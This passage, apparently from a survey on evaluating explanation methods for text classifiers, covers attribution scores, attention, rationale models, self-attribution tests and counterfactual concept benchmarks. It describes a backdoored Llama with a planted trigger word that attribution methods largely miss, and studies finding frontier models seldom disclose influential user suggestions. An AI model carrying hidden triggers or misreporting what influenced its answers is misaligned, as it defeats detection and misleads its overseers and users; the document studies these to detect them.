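The strongest evidence about the label heads comes from switching them off, which reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a contradictory name from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one percentage point. A developer could not have worked out which parts of the model to switch off from a list of word scores.

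### Larger language models

Few researchers have repeated such tests on larger language models with a cue they know the model uses. In the clearest case, Lee and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained a planted trigger, the rare word "Bumfuzzle". They trained one copy mildly and another so aggressively that its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 50% to 8%. Both copies gave the trained answer every time the trigger appeared. The table shows roughly what share of the positive attribution each method gave to the trigger.

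| Method | Aggressive training | Mild training |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking out one token at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP (a linear fit that approximates Shapley values) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The perfect score for blanking out tokens is less impressive than it looks because a single trigger is the ideal case for this method. Removing the trigger undoes the response, and removing anything else should change nothing. If either of two triggers were enough to cause the response, the method would give both a score of 0, as it does for "candlelight" or "vigil".

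The second column is more troubling because the mildly trained model responded to the trigger just as reliably, yet no method gave the trigger even a tenth of the attribution. Lee and colleagues do not explain this. The low attribution matters because the mildly trained model kept its other abilities, which makes it much more like a model people would use.

Integrated gradients came last on both models. Lee and colleagues blame the straight line between the baseline and the text, which passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. Madsen and colleagues blame the baseline. Models that learn to fill in masked words also learn to treat the mask symbol as "no information here", but models that learn to predict the next word, such as Llama, have no equivalent, and neither zeros nor padding has that meaning for them.

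*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on four Llama-type models, using 2,000 texts that join an irrelevant story to a passage answering a science question. Integrated gradients assigned more attribution to the story than to the labelled evidence for all four models. HETA, the method the paper proposes, ranked first for all four. It combines attention flow, the effect of masking a word, and second derivatives, which can detect a word's influence even where the gradient is zero.

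These results are hard to rely on. The score is the share of attribution on the evidence minus the share on the story, so it can't exceed 1. Yet the published scores for the new method are between 4.25 and 5.10. The known cause is uncertain too. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and a language model could answer "leaves" without using the passage.

Other recent tests on larger models have no known cause to check against, and instead compare the scores with the effect of removing or changing words. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 60 mistakes by language models and counts how many top-ranked tokens must be masked before the model drops its wrong answer. Relevance propagation passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Masking the tokens it ranked highest corrected the mistake in every case, while the plain gradient's ranking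 failed in some. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the measured effect of changing tokens in a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model. The correlation was weaker when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have scores close to zero, so noise determines their order.

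## Do models that point to their own evidence point to the right words?

Attribution scores are calculated on a finished classifier, but some models identify their own evidence while making the prediction. A network with attention gives every word a weight, a rationale model passes only some words to its classifier, and a language model can generate a description of what it relied on. These accounts need the same tests as attribution scores, even though they come from the model itself.

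### Attention weights

Zhou and colleagues trained an attention classifier on beer reviews. It turns each word i into a vector hᵢ that also reflects the surrounding words, gives each word a weight aᵢ, and predicts the label from the weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ. The weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.3 looks like 30% of the evidence.

The articles ("the" or "a") are the only clue to the label in these reviews, so the highly accurate classifier must have used them. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

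A likely reason is that the vector for "beer" in "the beer" can encode that the article was "the". The classifier can then put its attention weight on "beer" and still depend on the article. Attention shows which positions the classifier draws on, but the information at those positions may have come from elsewhere in the text.

Zhou and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on this dataset and 11 on each of two versions of it in which one half of each review contains uninformative articles as decoys.

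| Informative articles | Attention on them (mean ± standard deviation) | Their share of words | Mean attention on decoys | Decoys' share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4% | 7.9% | – | – |
| First half only | 15.9% ± 25.7% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half only | 12.0% ± 8.4% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

All the classifiers were over 97% accurate, so they all relied on the informative articles, however they distributed their attention. One classifier in the second row put nearly all its attention on those articles, but judging by the average, the other ten gave them only about 7% or 8% of theirs. Someone who had trained only the first of these would have concluded that attention points to the right words. In the third row, the decoys received slightly more attention than the words that determined the label.

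### Rationale models

A rationale model consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole text and marks each word 1 or 0, and the classifier predicts the label from the words marked 1, which form the rationale. Researchers train the two together to predict accurately, with a penalty that keeps the rationale short. Unlike attention, this design guarantees that the classifier never receives the other words.

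Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. One trains the selector by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The other replaces the selector's yes-or-no choices with continuous values so that ordinary gradient training works. When every article was informative, both versions did nearly as well as possible at almost every target length, from 7% to 15% of the words. At 15%, the best possible rationale contains every article, but articles make up only about half of it. The exception was the continuous version at 7%, which tended to select the first few words of a review.

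With decoys present, both versions still selected almost only articles, but some were decoys, especially in the version trained with reinforcement learning. The target length explains part of this, because only about 4% of the words were informative articles and a model that must select 9% has to include other words. It doesn't explain why the models selected decoys while missing some informative articles. Zhou and colleagues consider a decoy more misleading than an unrelated word, since it suggests that articles matter in both halves of the review.

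### How a sufficient rationale can mislead

A rationale is sufficient if the classifier can predict the label from it alone. A sufficient rationale may still contain words that don't matter, because adding decoy words to it leaves it sufficient.

A sufficient rationale can also omit causes. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", where either half shows that the review is positive. Suppose one half raises the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.95, and both halves together raise it to 0.99. The training loss, −ln p, falls from 0.69 to 0.05 with the first half, then only to 0.01 with the second. Training therefore does little to make the selector find the second half. Liu and colleagues instead reward the selector when the rationale produces a long vector inside the network, because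 networks tend to produce shorter vectors for input they haven't learned to use.

The selector can also fail in a stranger way. Because it reads the whole text, it can signal the label through which words it passes on. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a case where the selector passed on only a full stop from a positive beer review. If the selector passes on full stops from positive reviews but not from negative ones, the classifier can predict the label from the full stop. The rationale is then sufficient and faithful to the classifier, but it contains nothing about the beer. This can happen even if full stops are no more common in positive reviews, because the selector creates the correlation.

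Liu, Niu and colleagues also trained a classifier on a random 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% of the same fragments right. The high accuracy may reflect memorisation more than signalling, because it did not carry over to new reviews.

Their better evidence comes from a third network, an attacker, which searches each review for words that make the classifier predict the wrong label. It usually succeeded against the standard model, though some of its successes could come from genuine praise in a negative review. Training the classifier to give both labels equal probability on the words the attacker selected reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%. It also improved agreement with human-marked rationales in all nine beer-review settings, by up to 9 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100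 that combines precision and recall. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Sufficiency scores can't detect these failures. The scores use the prediction from the full text as their baseline, so they also depend on how the words outside the rationale affect the classifier. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) confirms this experimentally and concludes that sufficiency alone gives only relative information about a rationale.

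### Why selectors choose correlated words

Training a selector for accuracy amounts to maximising the mutual information between the rationale Z and the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a cause from a correlate.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Invariant Rationalization* with a beer's smell score. They treat the sentence about smell as the cause of the score, the overall verdict as partly a result of it, and the sentence about how the beer feels in the mouth (its palate) as only correlated with it. In their example, each of the three matches the score 90% of the time. Each therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the score, so the selector has no basis for choosing the smell sentence over the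 other two.

A limit on length can even favour a cue that merely correlates with the label, because an opinion may be spread over many words while the cue takes up only one. Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of film reviews, so that the punctuation matched the label 80% of the time on average. The standard rationale model selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews. Its accuracy was only 72% because the correlation was reversed in the test set.

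In the tests of attribution scores, selecting the planted token counted as a success because the classifier relied on it. Here it counts as a failure because the punctuation did not cause the reviewer's opinion. Researchers working on "causal rationalisation" try to change what the classifier relies on, so that a faithful rationale also includes the causes of the outcome.

### Training selectors to find causes

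Chang and colleagues' remedy uses data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. For example, 50% of reviews might praise the smell in one environment and 60% in another. Reviews that praise the smell have a positive score 90% of the time in both environments, but reviews with a positive overall verdict have a positive score 90% of the time in the first and 92.6% in the second. The method trains two classifiers on the rationale, one of which also receives the environment as an input, and penalises the selector if this extra input improves predictions. It doesn't improve them when the rationale is the sentence about smell.

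Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, propose a different penalty, which needs only one environment. For each selected word it checks, their method compares the probability of the correct label with and without that word, keeping the rest of the rationale fixed. The penalty is larger for words that make little difference. They then repeated the punctuation test on beer reviews. The table shows how often each method selected the planted punctuation.

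| Method | Film reviews (Chang and colleagues) | Beer aroma (Zhang and colleagues) | Beer palate (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rationale model | 78.2% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Environments | 0% | 40.3% | 7.2% |
| Necessity of each word | – | 37.9% | 3.0% |

The method that uses environments scored perfectly in the film test but not on the beer reviews. It detects differences between environments, and in the film test the punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Zhang and colleagues used a single rate of 80%, so the method may have had less of a difference to detect. Their own method did only slightly better on aroma. A weakness is that its check takes both probabilities from the classifier, so a comma passes if the classifier relies on it. The check also discourages including two words in a rationale when either would be enough, since removing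 one changes nothing.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, judge a rationale by the text that remains when it is removed. Removing a word merely correlated with the label shouldn't change the prediction if the causes are still in the text. The selector therefore maximises the difference between the predictions with and without the rationale, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

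In the example of the filter that blocks only "vigil", "candlelight" matched the filter's decision in 99% of messages. For an ideal classifier, the average divergence is 0 after removing "candlelight", 0.056 after removing "vigil" and 0.69 after removing both. If the rationale can contain only one word, the criterion correctly selects "vigil", though by a small margin. When two words are allowed, it wrongly adds "candlelight", which becomes informative once "vigil" is gone. Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case because it compares only rationales made up entirely of causes, entirely of correlates or entirely of noise.

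Another approach is to change the training data. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) train a selector, rewrite the passages it selects to express the opposite opinion, and add the rewritten reviews to the training data with the opposite label. For example, "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." becomes "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic." Praise for the taste now appears under both labels, so it predicts the smell score less well. Plyler and Chi then train a new selector on the enlarged dataset and repeat the process.

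This works only if the first selector is good enough. In a simplified model with one cause and one correlate, Plyler and Chi prove that the selector's error rate falls with each round if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, each round makes the selector more likely to choose the correlate. On six human-written datasets and two written by a language model, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested.

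Apart from the punctuation tests, the evidence for these remedies is mostly that the words they select agree with rationales marked by people. Liu and colleagues' removal criterion beat the best earlier method on this measure by up to 10.4 F1 points. But the marks show which sentences discuss a beer's smell or appearance, not what caused its score. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators assigned the scores after reading the comments. According to Chang and colleagues, the reviewers gave the scores themselves, so both the scores and the comments presumably came from drinking the beer. Higher agreement shows that a selector has found the relevant topic, which is useful, but not that it can find a cause.

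### Asking a language model what it relied on

A language model can describe its evidence in a sentence. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, had models classify texts by simple known rules and then asked them to state the rule. GPT-3 could not state seven of the ten rules, even after training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better.

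In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) study a related ability they call self-attribution. They give a model a question and a piece of information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. The model must end its response with a line that names any supplied information its answer depends on, or says "none". This task is coarser than finding the right words, because the model only has to name a source.

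To establish whether the information mattered, they ask the same question four more times without it. The information is influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four reruns. It is non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They leave out cases with exactly two. A model can then make two kinds of error:

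- An omission is a failure to name influential information.
- A false attribution names information that was not influential.

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never names the information scores 0.5.

This procedure identifies but-for causes, so information counts as non-influential if the model would have given the same answer without it, even if the model used it. Four reruns also leave some noise in the labels. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, an adopted suggestion has a 31% chance of being labeled influential and the same chance of being labeled non-influential, so no statement by the model about the suggestion's influence could be reliably right.

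Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions and found balanced accuracies from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1-sol (17%), named only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of non-influential ones.

They then trained four smaller open models, each on its own responses. They kept the reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line with the correct one, which the reruns had established. The table gives the error rates for user suggestions on 105 test questions.

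| Model | Omissions before → after | False attributions before → after | Balanced accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely made false attributions because it almost never named the suggestion. Training it on the same statements in shuffled order left its balanced accuracy at 0.50, so the gain came from the correct labels and not from practice with the format. Training it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not help the final answer that the user sees, where balanced accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.74 for the reasoning.

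The scores after training are less impressive when compared with a simple rule of naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. This rule scores 0.76–0.89, largely because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A fairer test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule can do no better than chance. On these answers, training raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for the DeepSeek model built on Qwen. These models had therefore learned something about when they depend on a suggestion. However, a model could do this by estimating from the question whether it would have answered correctly without the suggestion, rather than by observing its own reasoning. Zhou, Sang and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect.

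The ability also depends on which kinds of information the training covers. The full training used user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. It raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on two kinds it did not include, from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers placed in a question's metadata but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. After training on user suggestions alone, the model named either the user's suggestion or nothing, and its balanced accuracy at recognising the influence of tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

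## What if the cause is a concept rather than a fixed phrase?

Checking whether a method found a planted word is easy, but checking whether it found a concept, such as a polite tone, a job applicant's experience or a patient's dizziness, is harder because a concept has no fixed wording. One patient writes "dizzy", another writes "slightly off-balance", and a third describes holding on to the furniture. Searching for "dizzy" would miss the last two and wrongly count "I haven't felt dizzy at all". Attribution scores don't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide which words express dizziness and how to combine their scores.

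A counterfactual pair can measure a concept's effect however the concept is worded. Suppose two versions of a patient's account differ only in whether the patient is dizzy and in whatever the dizziness causes. The difference between the classifier's predictions for the two versions is the effect of the dizziness. An explanation method passes the test if it can predict that difference from the first version alone.

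### The effect of a concept on a prediction

Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels of a text x, and let x′ be the version in which a concept C has changed from c to c′. The individual causal concept effect is the difference between the two predictions:

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

The average causal concept effect covers all the texts that the process could produce:

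CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here E is an average, and do(C = c′) means setting the concept to c′ rather than selecting texts that already have that value. Selecting them would let a confounder, such as the restaurant's overall quality, distort the estimate.

Suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into bad, average and good. The table shows its predictions for two reviews that complain about a rude waiter, and for versions in which the waiter is friendly.

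| | Bad | Average | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1, rude waiter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Review 1, friendly waiter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Individual effect** | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Review 2, rude waiter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Review 2, friendly waiter | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Individual effect** | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| **Average effect** | −0.2 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

The average effect on the middle label is close to zero, but only because the two individual effects have opposite signs.

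### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind built from real texts. The researchers took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to make specific edits, such as making the opinion of the food negative without changing anything else. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unmentioned. Five people then labelled the concepts in each text and rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of them agreed that the edited concept had the intended value.

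Researchers can use the pairs to measure effects on human ratings as well as on a classifier. The table shows the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Service seems to affect BERT more than it affects people, although the two columns may not cover exactly the same pairs. An explanation of BERT should match the second column, even where BERT mispredicts people's responses.

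Abraham and colleagues tested six established methods against a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the concept values the edited review should have, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. Only two of the six methods did as well as the baseline on any measure.

The benchmark is limited by its short reviews and by a causal model with only four concepts, none of which influences another. The edited reviews are also only estimates of the correct counterfactuals, which are what the same diners would have written after a different dinner. Terrible food might have made a diner less patient with the waiter too, but the editors had not eaten the meals and were instructed to leave the comments about service unchanged.

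### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the editors with a process that they specify completely. They write an equation for each concept, which calculates its value from the concepts that influence it and some random noise. In one dataset, for example, a nurse's department D depends on gender G and race R:

D = round(0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + ε), limited to the range 0 to 3,

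where ε is the noise, G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and R is 0 for African Americans. A D of 1 means intensive care and a D of 2 means psychiatry.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a text that expresses the chosen values. It also receives a template for the structure of the text and a persona, which is a set of personal facts about the supposed author. Toker and colleagues turn off its random choice of words, because otherwise a second text could tell a different story for reasons unrelated to the concept. The templates and personas provide the variety that this removes. To make a counterfactual, they follow three steps:

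1. Keep the original noise values, template and persona.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

One published pair starts with James, an African American nurse in psychiatry. Changing the nurse's gender to female also changes the department to intensive care. This would happen if ε were 0.7, for instance, because D would be round(1.6) = 2 for a man and round(1.1) = 1 for a woman. The effect of gender on the prediction therefore includes any effect that passes through the department.

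There are three datasets, with texts of about 310 to 350 words:

| Dataset | Text | Concepts | Label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with the HR department | 7, such as age and department | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | 7 symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | 8, such as education and race | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

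In the disease dataset the label causes the concepts, because the disease produces the symptoms. In the other two, the concepts cause the label.

Toker and colleagues explain the predictions of five classifiers. They trained three on the generated texts: DeBERTa (a successor to BERT), T5 and a small Qwen model. The other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, classify the texts from a prompt without this training.

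Because the equations are known, Toker and colleagues can also compare a concept's effect on the true label with its effect on a model's prediction. In the CV dataset, changing whether an applicant has done volunteer work shifts the probabilities of the true labels by a total of 0.59 on average, but it shifts T5's predictions by only 0.07. T5 was still the most accurate of the three trained classifiers on that dataset, at 70%.

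### Eight ways to estimate an effect

The eight methods belong to four families.

- **Counterfactual generation** (one method) asks a language model to rewrite the text with the concept changed, then runs the classifier on the result. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, introduced prompts that tell the model to leave confounders unchanged. Toker and colleagues used Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and also told it which concepts the change might affect.
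- **Matching** (five methods) rewrites nothing. It searches a collection for texts that already have the new value and otherwise resemble the original. If the three best matches are m₁, m₂ and m₃, the estimate is [f(m₁) + f(m₂) + f(m₃)]/3 − f(x).
- **Concept erasure** (one method, LEACE) removes from the network's internal activations everything that a linear model could use to detect the concept, and measures how the output changes. Toker and colleagues used it only for diseases, because a symptom can be absent but an applicant's age cannot.
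- **Concept attribution** (one method, ConceptSHAP) finds a direction in the activations for each concept and divides the credit among the concepts using Shapley values. It ranks concepts for a whole dataset, not for a single text.

The five matching methods differ in how they measure similarity between texts. Two use a separate model to predict the texts' other concepts, then compare the predictions. The other three compare vectors from an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. One uses a general-purpose sentence encoder, one uses DeBERTa without fine-tuning, and one uses DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label.

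Toker and colleagues score the estimates in two ways. Error distance is the mean of three distances between the reference effect y and the estimate ŷ, so lower is better:

- ‖y − ŷ‖, the overall distance;
- 1 − y·ŷ/(‖y‖‖ŷ‖), the difference in direction;
- |‖y‖ − ‖ŷ‖|, the difference in size.

For the first restaurant review, y was (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3). If a method estimates (0, −0.1, +0.1), the three distances are 0.24, 0.06 and 0.23, and the error distance is 0.18. The estimated effect has nearly the right direction but is too small.

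Order-faithfulness builds on Gat and colleagues' condition that a method should rank one change above another only if its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues take two changes to the same text and subtract one effect from the other, for both the reference and the estimate. The score is the share of labels for which the two differences have the same sign. Suppose that spoiling the food in the first review has a true effect of (+0.4, +0.1, −0.5), and the method estimates (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1). Subtracting these from the effects of the friendly waiter gives (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8) for the reference and (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2) for the estimate. The signs agree for two labels out of three, so the score is 0.67. Because the score depends only on signs, a method whose estimates are all ten times too small can still score 1.

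### What the methods achieved on LIBERTy

The table shows averages over the three datasets and five classifiers, except for concept erasure, which covers only the disease dataset and the three trained classifiers.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
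| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching with a fine-tuned encoder was clearly the best method on average, but much of its lead comes from classifiers that resemble the encoder. It scored 0.16 and 0.88 when the classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 and 0.70 when the classifier was GPT-4o. The GPT-4o scores were only slightly better than the 0.52 and 0.68 from matching on predicted concept probabilities. For GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, counterfactual generation had a lower error than matching with the fine-tuned encoder (0.43 against 0.50). The average result is therefore unlikely to hold when the model being explained is a large language model.

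An order-faithfulness of 0.49 looks like guessing, since random signs would agree about half the time. But for Llama on the disease dataset, counterfactual generation scored only 0.10, far worse than guessing. This may be because many of the rewritten posts left Llama's output unchanged. The estimated effects would then be tied at zero, and a tie doesn't match either sign.

ConceptSHAP, which is not in the table, put only 33–45% of concept pairs in the right order over a whole dataset, compared with 78–88% for the fine-tuned encoder.

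### Why the winner changed

On CEBaB, by contrast, rewriting the reviews had worked better than matching them. Gat and colleagues found an average error of 0.30 when ChatGPT rewrote the reviews using three examples, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for random matching.

Toker and colleagues think this is because people and language models both edit by changing a few words to reflect the new value and leaving the rest alone. If a person's edit is the reference, a language model can score well by editing as a person would, even if neither edit matches what the original author would have written. On this view, CEBaB tests agreement between editors more than knowledge of causes.

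A second experiment by Gat and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They made a similar benchmark from tweets, using GPT-4 to edit the tweets into reference versions, and counterfactual generation again beat the best matching method (0.39 against 0.59). This suggests that references made by editing favour generation even when no person does the editing.

The disease dataset fits this explanation less well. If language models do badly on LIBERTy because their edits miss the consequences of a change, they should do best where a change has few consequences. Five of the seven symptoms influence nothing else in the causal model, so changing only the symptom is correct for these five. Yet counterfactual generation had its highest error on this dataset, at 0.67, compared with 0.47 for workplace violence and 0.52 for CVs.

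Another possible reason is that LIBERTy favours matching, just as CEBaB favours editing. GPT-4o wrote both the reference versions and the texts that the matching methods search, using the same kinds of templates, whereas Gemini had to edit an existing text. The causal models are also partly invented, so even a thorough understanding of hospitals would not let an editor predict that a particular nurse would have worked in intensive care if the nurse had been a woman.

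The choice of prompt probably mattered little. Toker and colleagues describe the one they used as the best of four, but in their comparison on CVs, a prompt that listed all the concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54 instead of 0.57). Both errors are much higher than the fine-tuned encoder's.

A newer language model might write better counterfactuals than Gemini-1.5-Pro, but not necessarily good ones. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues asked models to rewrite 2,377 short scenarios as if one event had been different. GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made valid edits only 52–56% of the time. The most common type of error was changing things that the event doesn't affect. In one scenario, a surgeon schedules an operation because of a broken femur. When asked to rewrite it as if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude removed the fracture, which the recommendation could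 not have affected. However, unlike the LIBERTy prompt, the requests did not list what should stay fixed.

Such mistakes matter outside these benchmarks because researchers also use concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares each concept's effect on a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mention it. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), applying that method to breast cancer recurrence data produced medically inconsistent counterfactuals.

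The order of the matching methods changed too. On CEBaB, an encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating did no better than random matching, with an error of 0.66 for each. This makes sense because such an encoder places reviews with similar ratings close together, so the best match tends to have the same predicted rating as the original, which makes the estimated effect too close to zero. Toker and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned encoder did best on LIBERTy because it learned from the task which texts are alike in relevant ways, but this doesn't explain why similar training failed on CEBaB. They also didn't test the matching method that did best on CEBaB, which Gat and colleagues trained to place each text close to ChatGPT's rewritten versions of it. So it is too early to recommend one kind of matching for every dataset.

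### Does the generated text express the concept?

The reference effects depend on GPT-4o writing what the causal model specified. If it is given "has certificates" but never mentions them, the classifier can't respond to the certificates, and the pair doesn't measure their effect. Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of the texts. They could find or infer 100% of the specified values in the disease posts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the CVs. If omissions were independent, the changed concept would be missing from at least one version in about 28% of the CV pairs. The disease posts are therefore the safest of the three to use, and *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has already reused them.

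GPT-4o can also change too much. In one published pair of CVs, the only concept that differs is the applicant's socioeconomic background, which goes from low to medium. But only the second version mentions opportunities to lead teams, and nothing in the causal model connects background with leadership. Fixing the randomness ensures that the same instructions produce the same text, but a small change in the instructions can still produce a large change in the text.

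Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold" because both the texts and the process that generates them are artificial. They still consider the counterfactuals exact in a formal sense, because the language model is part of that process and everything else in it is known or held fixed. They also argue that the causal models don't need to match the real world, since a faithful explanation only has to describe the classifier. This is a good answer to the complaint that the equations are invented, but it doesn't address the extra changes. The formal definition counts anything that GPT-4o alters in response to a new background as an effect of the background. If a classifier ignored background but rewarded leadership, the reference for this pair would show an effect of background, and a method that correctly reported none would lose points.

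## Do sparse autoencoders and machine-written hypotheses recover known features?

The tests with counterfactual pairs begin with a list of concepts, such as dizziness or education, and measure the effect of each. Someone who wants to know what gets messages blocked may have no such list. The convolutional network of Ayers and colleagues can find groups of similar phrases, but a person still has to name them. Newer methods also produce the names, as plain-language hypotheses such as "the message announces a memorial event". A hypothesis like this can cover messages that have no phrase in common.

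### From texts to written hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, build such a method around a sparse autoencoder. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into a list e of 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder rewrites e as the activations of M features, z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c)), where W, b and c are learned. TopK sets all but the k largest activations to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. A second set of weights rebuilds e from z, and training minimises the squared error of the result. With only k features available for each text, a feature tends to acquire one recognisable meaning.
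2. A regression with an L1 penalty predicts the outcome from the features. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly H features have nonzero coefficients.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a selected feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference. After several attempts, the researchers keep the description that best separates strong from weak activations in a sample of 200 texts.

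The method never involves examining a classifier trained on the texts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the method's hypotheses describe a labelled dataset rather than a model's behaviour. For the chat service, they would be guesses about the filter.

Movva and colleagues prove that an accurate description of a predictive feature must also be predictive. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when a text fits the description. The predictiveness of the description is S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|, the gap in the average outcome between texts that fit and texts that don't. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

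|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, with δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)).

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of messages, and the filter blocks 60% of those and 20% of the others, so S(Z) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If precision and recall are both 90%, δ is 0.11, and the description must separate blocked from allowed messages by at least 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.29. If both are 60%, δ is 0.44, which is larger than S(Z), so the theorem guarantees no separation. The theorem concerns only prediction, so a feature for "candlelight" could satisfy it as well as one for "vigil".

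### A test with known topics

Movva and colleagues tested the method on 11,979 Wikipedia articles and 21,149 legislative bills that people had already sorted into narrow topics, such as *The Simpsons* or the tax code. They labeled a text 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise. A harder version for the Wikipedia articles used the 15 most common topics. If the method recovers the known answers, it should write one hypothesis for each of these topics.

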